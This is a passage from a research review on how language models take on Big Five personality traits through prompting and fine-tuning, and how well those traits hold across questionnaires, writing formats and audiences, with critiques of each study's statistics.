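Prompting for openness had the largest effect of any trait on GPT-4's questionnaire answers but the smallest on how readers judged its stories. For two groups of equal size, the readers' correlation of 0.22 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.45, compared with 6.30 on the questionnaire. A tester who looked only at the questionnaire would conclude that the prompt had worked almost perfectly, even though people reading the stories could barely detect the trait.

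Individual readers who did not know an AI had written the stories identified the assigned level of extraversion 68 per cent of the time, but agreeableness only 51 per cent. The majority view of the readers was correct for 84 per cent of stories on extraversion and 69 per cent on agreeableness. Random guessing would match or beat the agreeableness score, 22 of 32 stories, about once in 40 attempts. The agreeableness result is therefore suggestive, while the extraversion result is solid.

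GPT-4 also judged the stories and identified extraversion correctly 97 per cent of the time. It had written the stories itself, and may associate the same details with extraverts when reading as when writing. It gave the stories almost perfect marks for quality, but human readers gave them lower marks.

Readers' ratings matched the characters' questionnaire scores less closely when the readers were told that an AI wrote the stories. With 160 ratings in each condition, only the drop for extraversion is large enough to be convincing. Readers who knew also found the stories less personal (an average of 3.99 out of 5, compared with 4.32), but rated readability and believability about the same. Perhaps readers stop treating the events as clues to the author when they know that nobody lived through them. Chatbot users normally know that an AI wrote the text, so they may notice a prompted personality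 less than readers in a blind test do.

Readers' weak openness scores for the stories are compatible with the strong results for social media posts, because the prompts and scoring differed. The prompts for the posts changed one trait at a time and repeated "extremely" before each adjective in a long list, and a program scored the results. The prompts for the stories covered five traits at once, with one description for each, and ordinary readers did the scoring.

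### Unflattering traits

Prompts for unflattering traits often have less effect on weaker models. When Serapio-García and colleagues prompted Mixtral 8x7B for extreme agreeableness, its median agreeableness score was 4.47, close to the maximum of 5. When they prompted it for extreme disagreeableness, the score was 2.23, well above the minimum of 1. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 3.74 for neuroticism when prompted for the highest level. Training that rewards kind, calm answers would explain both results. But GPT-4o reached 1.07 for agreeableness and 4.60 for neuroticism when prompted for these extremes, so the limit doesn't apply to all models.

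A fair comparison has to allow for the model's default scores. *BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested two sizes of Llama 3 on a 120-item version of the IPIP-NEO, with and without an instruction to show a trait. The percentages below give the change in score as a share of the distance from the default to the end of the scale. For example, the larger model's agreeableness rose from 4.0 to 4.8, which is 80 per cent of the distance to 5.

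| Model and trait | Default | Prompt for the flattering end | Prompt for the unflattering end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, agreeableness | 3.2 | 4.6 (78%) | 2.3 (41%) |
| Llama 3 70B, agreeableness | 4.0 | 4.8 (80%) | 1.1 (97%) |
| Llama 3 8B, neuroticism | 3.0 | 2.6 (20%) | 4.2 (60%) |
| Llama 3 70B, neuroticism | 2.3 | 1.7 (46%) | 4.9 (96%) |

The smaller model was harder to make disagreeable than agreeable, as the usual account predicts, but it was easier to make anxious than calm. Prompts moved the larger model almost all the way to the disagreeable and anxious ends of the two traits. A large model's default kindness therefore does little to stop a prompt from making it rude, at least on a questionnaire, which doesn't test whether the model would stay rude through a long conversation.

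### Unrealistic combinations of traits

Prompting can produce the right score on every trait and still produce an unrealistic group of characters. People's traits are partly correlated; in Carpi and De Vincenzo's sample of Italian students, for example, those with higher neuroticism tended to have lower extraversion and openness. The 32 profiles in the five-trait tests include every combination equally often, so even if a model followed all of them perfectly, neuroticism and extraversion would be uncorrelated.

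This hardly matters for a single chatbot, but it matters a great deal for simulating a thousand customers or survey respondents, because a study of which traits go together among them would mostly reflect how the prompts were designed.

Letting the model choose the personalities doesn't solve the problem. When Carpi and De Vincenzo asked GPT-4-turbo to answer as an unspecified student, most correlations between traits fell to nearly zero, but conscientiousness and agreeableness were too strongly correlated. When they added details such as age and housing, the answers varied more, but some correlations changed sign, especially those with neuroticism. Both sets of simulated students were also less conscientious and more agreeable, extraverted and open than the real ones.

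Carpi and De Vincenzo's prompts described students' circumstances without mentioning traits, so their results are only indirect evidence about trait prompts. They suggest that the added details may cue demographic stereotypes or lead the model to answer separately for each trait. They also cite a 2025 study in which Wang, Zhao and colleagues asked GPT models to imitate specified personalities and got traits that were unrealistically separate from one another.

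For a simulated group, a better method is to base each prompt on one real person's complete set of five scores, then compare the correlations between traits in the model's answers with those in the original data.

### Training a personality into a model

The alternative to prompting is to change the model itself. *From Representations to Behaviors*, a 2026 paper on personality in language models, lists several ways to do this, including "trait-specific adapters", which add a small set of parameters for each trait, and further training on text labelled with traits. Developers hope that a model trained on how people with a trait actually write will rely less on stereotypes.

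Li and colleagues tested this with 100,000 short dialogues. They first trained a version of Llama 3 8B, which they call an expert, on about 846,000 Facebook posts labelled with their authors' traits. They then used it to steer a second model as it wrote replies in everyday social situations. At each word, they combined the two models' scores for every possible next word:

*z* = *z*_base + γ*z*_expert

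A larger γ gives the expert more influence. Llama 3 was then trained in two ways on replies written at high and low levels of each trait. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to imitate the replies, and direct preference optimisation taught it to prefer a reply at the requested level to one at the opposite level. The table compares the resulting gap between high and low scores, averaged over the five traits, with the gap from prompting alone.

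| Method | BFI, 8B | BFI, 70B | IPIP-NEO, 8B | IPIP-NEO, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 2.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Ten sample dialogues in the prompt | | 1.9 | | 1.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.8 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Preference optimisation | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 3.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training outperforms prompting, but its advantage over a plain instruction is at most 0.3 points, and on one test of the smaller model there is none. The trained models' prompts also named the trait and level, so the study compared an instruction alone with an instruction plus training. Sample dialogues, which take longer to write, did much worse than an instruction.

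Supervised fine-tuning had a clearer advantage over prompting in avoiding side effects. The 70B model scored 59.8 on mathematics with no personality prompt, but 29.1 when prompted to be highly neurotic and 32.1 when prompted to be low in conscientiousness. When it was fine-tuned for these traits instead, it scored 59.4 and 62.5. Preference optimisation did not prevent the drop for high neuroticism, where the model scored 22.1. Anyone who prompts an assistant to take on a personality should therefore check that it can still perform its tasks.

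Li and colleagues also report that supervised fine-tuning brought the correlations between traits closer to those seen in people. This may be a better reason to fine-tune a model than the small gain in range.

In *PsychAdapter*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) set traits with numbers instead of words. They feed five numbers, one per trait, into every layer of the model. A value of 0 represents an average person, and +3 represents someone about three standard deviations above average. The connections that carry these numbers add less than 0.1 per cent to the model's parameters. Vu and colleagues trained these connections on social media and blog posts, using another program's estimates of the writers' traits.

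Two psychologists with doctorates then read sets of five short texts and sorted them into low, neutral and high levels of a trait. They were right 87.3 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. They did much better than the PersonaLLM readers, but their task was easier because they could compare three levels side by side. The texts also expressed the traits bluntly: those written for low agreeableness often contained swearing, and those for high extraversion talked about parties.

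An LLM judge matched the text to the intended level, out of five, 77 per cent of the time for PsychAdapter and 53 per cent for ordinary prompting. Both used Gemma 2B, a very small model that would probably follow any complicated prompt poorly. Vu and colleagues did not test models with 70 billion parameters or more, so their result is weak evidence about whether PsychAdapter would beat a good prompt on a leading model.

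Training can also fail to produce the requested traits. Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, trained five models, the largest being GPT-3.5, on the student essays and the writers' trait labels. They then requested each of the 32 combinations of high and low traits and counted how many times the questionnaire results matched the request on all five traits. Guessing would match one of the 32 on average. The best result in the main comparison was three matches, from Gemma 7B before any training.

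Rajput and colleagues argue that studies overstate their success by scoring one trait at a time. The arithmetic supports them, because a model that gets each trait right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, gets all five right only 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). At 62 per cent per trait, the figure is about 9 per cent, or three profiles in 32.

Models may still be able to express a full profile. GPT-3.5 matched only one profile here before training, but in PersonaLLM it separated high from low on all five traits. Rajput and colleagues' prompts used odd phrases, such as "positive in neuroticism" for an anxious person, and their answer scale ran from 1 for "very much like me" to 5 for "not like me at all". The essays are also a poor source of personality cues, as LLM judges' weak results on them show.

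They also found that training made questionnaire answers 15 to 33 per cent less variable, which they interpret as greater reliability. But they calculated the variation across the 32 requested profiles, so some of the drop could mean that the trained models distinguished less between profiles, which would be a failure.

In *Beyond Persona Prompting*, Milano and Marocco (2026) directly addressed the correlations between traits. They trained small additions to two models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3 8B, on questionnaire answers from 15,775 people. Like PsychAdapter, their method takes five numerical trait scores as input. To simulate a population, they drew sets of scores that were correlated as they are in people, then sampled an answer to each item.

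They then used factor analysis, which finds groups of items that rise and fall together. Each item has a loading, a number showing how closely it follows a group. Tucker's congruence compares the loadings in people (*a*) with those in the model's answers (*b*):

φ = Σ*aⱼbⱼ* / √(Σ*aⱼ*² × Σ*bⱼ*²)

A value of 1 means the patterns are the same, and researchers usually call 0.85 to 0.94 fair similarity. Two halves of the human sample reached 0.99 on the items Milano and Marocco kept out of training.

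| Method, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Items kept out of training | A different questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| No trait information | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Trait levels described in the prompt | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Trait scores given as numbers in the prompt | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Trained additions | 0.84 to 0.86 | 0.79 to 0.80 |

The trained versions also reproduced the human pattern of correlations between traits, matching it with a correlation of 0.95. Milano and Marocco had supplied those correlations when they drew the scores, so this shows only that the model preserved them. A better test used questionnaires on other subjects. Simulated people with high conscientiousness had more grit, meaning perseverance, as real people do. However, grit also correlated with openness at 0.37, compared with 0.08 in real people, so the simulated people still tended to have all the good qualities together.

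Milano and Marocco compared training with prompting only on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, in a single training run, and they scored only questionnaire answers, not written text. Their results are a good reason to consider training for a simulated survey. For a letter or a chatbot, the results from larger models support starting with a list of adjectives, which takes almost no effort to try.

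## Testing whether personality holds across writing formats

A trait prompt that makes a model's letters lively may have less effect on its reviews. To test this, a researcher keeps the model, the facts and the persona the same and changes only the format. The researcher then needs to compare the shift in trait scores with the variation between repeated runs, and with how much people's writing shifts between the same formats.

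Changing only the format takes some care because other things tend to change with it. A condolence letter goes to a widow and a review goes to strangers, so a difference between them could come from the reader rather than the format. A cleaner test would be to request an email, a social media post and a short essay based on the same facts about Mr Harris's bakery, each about 200 words long and written for the shop's regular customers.

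The human texts usually limit how precise the answer can be. In the earlier example of letters and reviews, the model's neuroticism scores shifted by 0.1 points more than people's. Suppose that the scores within one format have a standard deviation of 0.25 for the model and 0.6 for people, and that each of the four groups has 40 texts. The standard error of this extra shift is then:

√(0.25²/40 + 0.25²/40 + 0.6²/40 + 0.6²/40) = 0.145

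The extra shift is 0.1 points, with a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.28, so it could easily be chance. Ten times as many human texts would narrow the interval to ±0.14, but ten times as many model texts would only narrow it to ±0.27.

When the model is given a persona, the tester should also compare opposite versions of it. If "extremely talkative" and "extremely silent" characters differ by three points in posts but only one in emails, the prompt has less effect in emails, even if the two characters' average score is the same in both formats. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han and colleagues found this pattern in dialogue, where the same trait prompts produced clear differences in icebreaking but smaller ones in negotiation and survival tasks.

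The fullest comparison of traits across formats has no human texts to compare with, and the best-controlled comparison measures style instead of traits.

### Forty-four personas in five formats

In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) tested five open models from 2024. The models came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and had 3 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model one-sentence personas, such as "You are a character who is happy". The 44 personas covered two moods, six occupations, four political positions and all 32 combinations of high and low Big Five traits. The models did five kinds of task with each persona and repeated each task five times.

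| Format | Task | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Questionnaires on happiness, politics, occupation and the Big Five, one item at a time | Scoring key |
| Essay | A personal story of 800 words | GPT-4o |
| Social media | Twenty Facebook status updates | GPT-4o |
| Single answer | Eight questions, on subjects such as work, family and music | GPT-4o |
| Conversation | The same questions, then a reply from a small model and a second answer | GPT-4o, reading both answers |

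GPT-4o labelled every text on every characteristic, whatever the persona, so an economist's essay also got a label for extraversion. It had to choose between options such as "extrovert or introvert" and rate its confidence from 1 to 4. On 100 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, the kappa between their labels and GPT-4o's was 0.68.

Reusens and colleagues measured consistency with normalised entropy, which describes how evenly the outputs spread over the possible labels:

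entropy = −Σ *P*(*x*) log *P*(*x*) / log |*X*|

*P*(*x*) is the share of outputs with label *x*, and |*X*| is the number of possible labels, which is six for occupations and two for everything else. The entropy is 0 when all ten outputs get the same label and 1 when the labels are evenly split. If nine outputs get the label "happy" and one gets "sad", the entropy is −(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1) / log 2, or about 0.47, so one differing output in ten is enough to move the score almost halfway to the maximum.

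Surveys, essays and social media posts had the lowest entropy, so personas were most consistent there. In these three formats, models were also more consistent on characteristics named in the persona than on those left out (*p* < 0.001). In single answers and conversations, this difference was not significant (*p* = 0.10 and 0.09), though there may be a small one. A persona that worked well in a questionnaire may therefore not work as well in a chatbot.

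Reusens and colleagues also found mostly low correlations between formats, so a persona that was consistent in surveys was not necessarily consistent in essays. The main exception was that single answers predicted conversations well.

But the tasks differed in more than format. The essay prompt was the same in every run, while the chat questions covered eight subjects, so the chat scores include differences between subjects. The model was instructed to reflect the person's character in the status updates, which were the most consistent format, but not in the chat replies. An 800-word story also reveals more about its narrator than a reply about music. The results are a fairly good guide to which formats are likely to show a persona, but weak evidence that format itself causes the differences.

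Entropy also doesn't capture changes between formats, because Reusens and colleagues calculated it within each format and then averaged the results. A persona that came across as introverted in every essay and extraverted in every post would still average a perfect 0. They also report average labels, which would reveal such a reversal. Happy personas scored close to the happy end and sad ones close to the sad end, so there were few reversals of mood. Antagonistic, unconscientious and neurotic personas scored nearer the middle, which could mean that the label changed between formats, that it varied within them, or that many texts gave no clear sign of the trait.

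### Neutral answers count as inconsistent

When GPT-4o's confidence was only 1 or 2, Reusens and colleagues treated the answer as neutral and spread it evenly over the possible labels. Eight "happy" outputs and two neutral ones therefore count as nine happy and one sad, which again gives an entropy of 0.47. Ten neutral outputs give an entropy of 1, the same as for a model that switches between happy and sad at random.

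Reusens and colleagues reason that a consistent persona has to be noticeable. This makes sense for someone who wants users to recognise a character, but it treats failing to show a trait and contradicting it as the same problem. A character with socialist views who answers a question about music without mentioning politics hasn't contradicted anything. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that political beliefs and occupations rarely came up in such answers.

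Some of the inconsistency in chat therefore comes from neutral answers, which don't express a trait either way. These answers also push the scores for named and unnamed characteristics towards the same maximum, which makes any advantage for the named ones harder to detect.

Reporting the share of neutral answers separately would fix this. Suppose GPT-4o labels four of ten answers "introvert" and the other six neutral. Under the published rule, the entropy is 0.88, which looks like near-random behaviour. Without the neutral answers, the entropy is 0, and the tester can see that the persona showed in only 40 per cent of the answers but that none were labelled "extrovert".

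### Default traits were steadier than prompted ones

The table gives the average entropy over the five formats. The first four columns of figures are for characteristics specified in the persona. The last column is for Big Five traits, averaged over three other types of persona: those specifying a mood, an occupation or a political position instead.

| Model | Mood | Occupation | Politics | Big Five, named | Big Five, not named |
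|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

In all five models, Big Five traits were slightly less consistent when the prompt set them than when it didn't. Across all characteristics combined, prompting increased consistency, but the other characteristics, such as occupation, drove that result. Models seldom mention an occupation unless they are assigned one, so assigning one makes them much more consistent on that characteristic. Prompting has less to add for personality, because GPT-4o can recognise a model's personality even when the prompt doesn't set one.

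Reusens and colleagues call these effects on unnamed characteristics "spillover" and attribute them to defaults and stereotypes. Unless the persona suggested otherwise, the models wrote as happy, agreeable, conscientious and open people. Many of the 32 personality personas go against this default, and the models had trouble sustaining antagonism and low conscientiousness. The default also persisted with more detailed personas. Qwen wrote as five characters from a public collection, including a data scientist and a fan of Bristol's underground music, and its Big Five entropy stayed between 0.13 and 0.27 even though no description named a trait.

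Stereotypes account for the rest. Qwen's sad characters seemed more introverted, less conscientious and less open than its happy ones. Its right-wing and authoritarian characters were less agreeable than their opposites, and every occupation except the economist produced an extravert. Telling a model to write as a nurse therefore also sets personality traits, so a tester should score all five traits even when the persona mentions none.

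Some of these stereotypes may come from the judge, GPT-4o, which could have labeled a writer an "introvert" because the writer was an economist. Surveys don't have this problem because they are scored with a key, so separate spillover figures for surveys and essays would help show how much comes from the judge.

### Continuing someone else's text

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used a design much closer to the ideal test. They took human texts in many genres, gave a model the first 500 words of each, and told it to continue in the same manner and style. They then compared the continuation with what the author wrote next, so the topic, genre and opening were the same for both. They tested 16 models in English and repeated the experiment in Czech with those that could produce usable text.

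They measured register, the way language varies with its situation and purpose, using a method from the linguist Douglas Biber. For English, it counts 67 grammatical and vocabulary features and combines those that tend to occur together into six dimensions. One dimension runs from "involved" writing, which is informal and interactive, with many second-person pronouns and present-tense verbs, to writing dense with information. The Czech version has 137 features and eight dimensions.

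On each dimension, a model's score is:

*b* = (mean difference between human and model continuations) / (standard error of the difference between the two halves of the human texts)

The denominator allows for changes that people make within a single text. In the English human texts, the second half was on average 1.5 points less involved than the first.

The score is easy to misread because it is measured in standard errors, which shrink as the number of texts grows. With 400 texts, the standard error is a twentieth of the standard deviation, so a score of 40 would mean a shift of two standard deviations. Using four times as many texts would double the score even if the writing stayed the same.

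In English, most models differed from human writers in the same ways. Their continuations were less involved, more informational and less abstract than the human ones. They also made references more explicit, while people relied more on the reader's knowledge of the time and place. Explicitness was the hardest dimension for models to match. They had little trouble matching how narrative a text was, or its use of the loosely added detail typical of unplanned speech.

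The shifts were larger in Czech. Most models wrote more factually than the Czech authors, kept more closely to one topic and addressed the reader less. The best overall score in Czech, from Claude 3 Opus, was about 40, roughly the same as the worst models' scores in English. The size of the two text collections affects that comparison, but some models also missed on all eight Czech dimensions, and none missed on every dimension in English. A tester who needs a persona in Czech should not rely on results from English.

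Base models often matched human style better than tuned ones. In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B matched the human authors about as closely as the two halves of their own texts matched each other. The tuned version failed on some texts, and its continuations of those texts fell at almost the same point on two dimensions, however much the originals differed.

GPT-3.5 is a better example of why format matters. Milička and colleagues compared its chat version with a text-completion version, which had also had some preference training. The two versions differed in involvement and narrativity mainly when writing fiction, including humour, mystery and romance, and hardly at all in news and academic prose. A test that used only news articles would have missed most of these differences.

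When Milička and colleagues replaced their short system prompt with the long one that ChatGPT used in 2023, GPT-3.5's style changed considerably in every genre. Changing the temperature had no systematic effect.

These results show how well a model can keep up another writer's style, which is harder than writing a letter in its own style. They also include no trait scores. Readers might see less involved writing as less extraverted, but nobody in this study judged the writers' personalities.

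*Unstructured Minds, Predictable Machines* (Dzhubaeva, Trinley and Pissani, 2025) did score traits in a similar experiment. Two small models continued students' stream-of-consciousness essays, and a classifier rated the results. The models' openness scores were between 0.18 and 0.30, against 0.49 for the students. In Sotto Porat and Rabinovich's Reddit study, models scored higher than people on openness. The two studies used different models and classifiers, so they don't show whether the format reversed the difference.

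The classifier's other scores also look suspicious. Every set of model texts scored either about 0.9 for extraversion and 0.3 for agreeableness, or about 0.33 for extraversion and 0.95 for agreeableness. One model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, switched from one pattern to the other after it had reasoned about its answer. Dzhubaeva and colleagues call this a dramatic shift in personality, but also urge caution because of the classifier's limits. A classifier that defaulted to one of two results, regardless of the text, would produce the same scores.

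### Emotional tone in poems, tweets and emails

In *Decoding AI Authorship*, Alsadhan (2026) tested whether language models' reputation for cheerfulness holds in poetry and political speech. Three models wrote poems in the style of Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth, and tweets in the style of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. LIWC scored the tone of each text from 0 (negative) to 100 (positive). The table gives the medians.

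| | Original author | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitman, poems | 51 | 66 | 72 | 45 |
| Wordsworth, poems | 63 | 85 | 85 | 61 |
| Trump, tweets | 20 | 76 | 34 | 3 |
| Obama, tweets | 20 | 97 | 78 | 89 |

GPT-4o and Claude showed the consistent positivity bias that Alsadhan reports in both kinds of writing, but Gemini was more positive than the original only when imitating Obama. Its imitations of Whitman and Trump were significantly more negative than the originals, so it probably exaggerated Trump's anger, whereas GPT-4o removed it.

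The tweet scores need caution. Trump and Obama have the same median, 20.23, which is unlikely for two such different writers. The tweets averaged only 15 to 18 words, so this is probably the score LIWC gives a text with no emotion words. If so, a single "great" could move a tweet most of the way up the scale, and the models' higher scores may mean only that more of their tweets contained such a word. The poems averaged about 200 words, so the gaps of 14 to 23 points for GPT-4o and Claude are better evidence. But the study didn't use both poems and tweets from any of the four authors, so it can't separate the effect of format from the effect of author.

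*Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which the player, as a human resources officer, writes emails to solve awkward problems, such as refusing a new employee a private office. Gemini 3 Flash rated more than 600 emails by people and models for empathy and formality on scales from 1 to 7. The models' emails were mostly both formal and empathetic, while people's emails varied much more and included curt, casual ones. When models rewrote people's emails, they made them more formal and empathetic, and the emails that were least formal and empathetic to begin with changed most.

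This tendency was hard to override by instruction. Nguyen and colleagues told Qwen 3 30B to rewrite emails to score 1 out of 7 on both scales, but the model failed. It did better when the prompt included curt emails written by people as examples. In *BIG5-CHAT*, sample dialogues worked less well than a plain instruction, but the scores there came from questionnaires. Both examples and plain instructions are worth trying for a brusque email.

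The human emails may overstate how much people's tone varies at work. The players were writing to characters in a game, and Nguyen and colleagues think some of the curtness came from annoyance after repeated failures.

### Replies, news and reviews

A model's emotional tone can depend on whether it replies to a text or continues it. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, took about 23,000 posts on climate change from Reddit and Twitter. Four models either replied to each post or continued it as if they were its author, and a classifier sorted the results into six emotions and a neutral category. When Gemma continued angry Reddit posts, 34 per cent of the continuations were still angry. When it replied, more than half of its replies to posts in every emotional category were neutral. The other models also generally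 expressed stronger anger and fear in continuations than in replies.

Because both tasks began with the same posts, the topic can't explain the difference. The model's role might, since it writes as the angry person when continuing a post and to that person when replying. Xu and colleagues compared the outputs with the original posts, not with people's replies. People may also be calmer when they answer an angry post than when they write one, so the neutral replies may not be peculiar to models.

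Results for other formats are mixed. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) reviews 44 studies, including one on news and one on hotel reviews. AI-written news had less fear and anger than human news, while AI-written hotel reviews were more emotional than human ones. These findings are compatible, because a text can contain less anger and more delight. The two studies also came from different research teams and used different models, so the format may not be the reason for the difference.

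Few of the other studies in the review help settle this. Terčon and Dobrovoljc found only one that compared genres extensively. That study found more persuasive language in AI-written academic texts than in human-written ones, but less in AI-written essays and conversations, so a single figure for how persuasive models are would have been misleading. Of the 44 studies reviewed, 40 included English, 25 used GPT-3.5, and only nine tried more than one prompt.

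### How tone survives a request for neutral rewriting

Another way to test tone is to try to remove it. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) did this in *DSIPA* to detect machine-written text. They had GPT-4 rewrite texts by people and by models with instructions such as "Rewrite this objectively and without emotion", then measured how much the sentiment changed. The texts were news articles, student essays, academic abstracts, restaurant and shop reviews, and computer code.

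A scorer gives each text three probabilities, for negative, neutral and positive sentiment. The distance between the original and the rewrite is the sum of the absolute differences between the natural logarithms of these probabilities, averaged over several rewrites. If a person's review scores 0.05, 0.20 and 0.75, and its rewrite scores 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20, the distance is 0.69 + 1.25 + 1.32, or about 3.27. If a model's review goes from 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35 to 0.05, 0.70 and 0.25, the distance is only about 0.49.

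Sentiment varied less in the models' texts than in people's texts in all five formats. Within a text, the average change in sentiment between neighbouring sentences was also smaller, at about 0.15 for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro compared with about 0.31 for people. The gap was visible even in news and academic abstracts, where people have less freedom to vary their tone.

Li and colleagues call this "emotional response inertia" and attribute it to how models learn to write. But a fairly neutral text has little emotion to remove, as in the invented example, and the log scale doesn't fully correct for that. The rewriter was also a language model, so it may have made fewer changes to text that resembled its own. Either could produce the result even if the model that wrote the original had no stable disposition. The experiment is good evidence that models' tone varies less than people's in several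 formats, but it compared each text only with its own rewrite, so it doesn't show that one model keeps the same tone from a review to an essay.

### Tone is not a substitute for traits

Most of this research measures tone or style, and only two of the studies score the Big Five.

| Study | What it scores | Formats | Human texts for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusens and colleagues | Big Five, mood, politics, occupation | Surveys, essays, posts, chat | None |
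| Dzhubaeva and colleagues | Big Five | Stream-of-consciousness essays | Same format |
| Milička and colleagues | Style | Many written genres | Same format |
| Alsadhan | Tone and style | Poems, tweets | Same format |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Empathy and formality | Emails | Same format |
| Xu and colleagues | Emotions | Replies, continuations | Original posts only |
| Li and colleagues, *DSIPA* | Sentiment | News, essays, abstracts, reviews, code | Same format |

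We can't infer the missing trait results from the tone results. A neutral reply to an angry post could strike a reader as calm, considerate or cold, and those impressions would lead to different scores for neuroticism and agreeableness. A formal, empathetic email may seem agreeable or impersonal. A steady trait score also doesn't imply a steady tone, because an agreeable writer can write both a sad letter and a cheerful note to a child.

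*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different expressive styles changed the Big Five scores of dialogues even when the prompt specified no trait. A format that calls for a different style could therefore change the scores even if the persona stays the same.

A tester can check whether tone explains a gap in neuroticism scores between letters and reviews by scoring each text for both traits and tone, then comparing letters and reviews with similar valence and arousal. If the gap disappears, the trait score probably reflected tone. This only works if the letters and reviews overlap in tone, so the tester may need to request some cheerful letters and some gloomy reviews.

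## Testing whether personality holds across audiences

People write differently for different readers, so a tester who changes only the audience has to distinguish ordinary adjustments to the reader from a change in the model's apparent personality.

A model can get information about its audience in several ways. The prompt may specify the reader, as in "write this for a seven-year-old". The user's spelling and vocabulary may suggest an age or profession. The prompt may also mention an observer, such as a researcher who will read a conversation between other people.

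The linguist Allan Bell drew similar distinctions in his 1984 theory of audience design, which holds that people vary their style mainly in response to who is listening. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) summarise his categories in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*. Addressees are the people a speaker is talking to, auditors are other listeners whom the speaker acknowledges, and overhearers are listeners outside the conversation. Bell expected addressees to affect style most.

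Howard Giles and other researchers study a related habit called accommodation, in which speakers adapt to each other. One form is convergence, in which a speaker starts to talk more like the other person, for example by picking up their words or matching their sentence length.

### Readers named in the prompt

In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large write short messages promoting either fossil fuels or clean energy. The prompts specified the reader's sex, age group and region of the United States, and a theme such as the economy or patriotism. Each model wrote 440 messages, and classifiers scored the messages for formality and emotions.

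All three models wrote less formally for readers aged 18 to 24 than for those over 65, by about 7 to 13 points out of 100. The effect of age on emotional tone depended on the theme. GPT-4o's messages about the economy expressed more sadness and grief when written for the oldest readers than for the youngest. Messages about patriotism generally expressed more admiration, pride and sadness when written for older readers.

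The formality result is fairly solid, but the emotion results are not. The design has each model write only 10 patriotic messages and 20 about the economy for each age group. The classifier has 28 categories, so testing each at the usual 5 per cent level should produce one or two false positives per comparison. Islam also reports that the models used more warm words for older readers when the prompt gave no theme or region. Those figures come from 16 messages per model and can't be right as described, because they show each of the four age groups getting more warm words than the other three combined.

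The prompts asked for messages tailored to a group, which invites stereotypes more than simply asking for a message to someone. The study also had no human-written messages to show how much people would adjust.

A prompt can also describe the reader's personality. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Płudowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Patterns of Personalized Persuasion in Large Language Models*, told 19 models to persuade someone with a low, medium or high level of one Big Five trait. The topics were controversial, such as abortion and the death penalty. The models completed 9,171 of the 11,400 tasks. The researchers used LIWC to count the words in the responses.

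| Reader high in | Words that changed | Average change, in percentage points | Models with a significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | Anxiety | +0.41 | 9 |
| Neuroticism | Negative emotion | +0.56 | 6 |
| Conscientiousness | Achievement | +0.44 | 5 |
| Openness | Thinking and knowing | −1.76 | 2 |

(Compared with readers low in the same trait.)

A rise of 0.41 points is about one extra anxiety word in every 250. The averages leave out models with no significant change, so they overstate the effect across all the models tested. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues found no important word categories for extraverted or agreeable readers. These models are old, so the results may not apply to current ones.

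The neuroticism result also shows that a scorer can mistake the reader's personality for the author's. "You may be worried about this" contains an anxiety word, but that word describes the reader, and a calm writer could write the sentence.

### How far models copy a user's style

Models also adapt to users without being told to. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, took conversations from language-learning dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews. They gave a model at least the first five turns and had it write one speaker's remaining lines. They tested 16 Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, half of them base and half instruction-tuned.

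They then compared each new line with the one just before it. For length, the similarity score was:

similarity = 1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the lengths of the two lines, so an 8-word answer to a 12-word question scores 1 − 4/20, or 0.8. They used the same formula for function words such as pronouns and articles. They also measured how many proper nouns the model repeated and how many new words it introduced. For comparison, they scored the original speaker's line at that point and a random line from another conversation.

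| Feature | Model closer than a random line | Model closer than the original speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 81% | 63% |
| Few new words | 85% | 79% |
| Repeated proper nouns | 100% | 35% |
| Function words | 92% | 10 to 56%, depending on the type |

(Share of the 48 combinations of model and data set with a significant difference.)

Models nearly always matched the conversation to some degree, often more than people did. Base models generally matched it more than tuned ones, though tuned models repeated more names. But some of the apparent matching came from words that neither speaker used. If one speaker doesn't use a quantifier such as "some", and the model rarely uses quantifiers anyway, their lines match even though the model hasn't adapted.

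Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, avoided this problem with a different measure and used real conversations between people and ChatGPT. The score for a word or type of word *t* is:

convergence = *P*(reply contains *t*, given that the other speaker just used *t*) − *P*(reply contains *t*)

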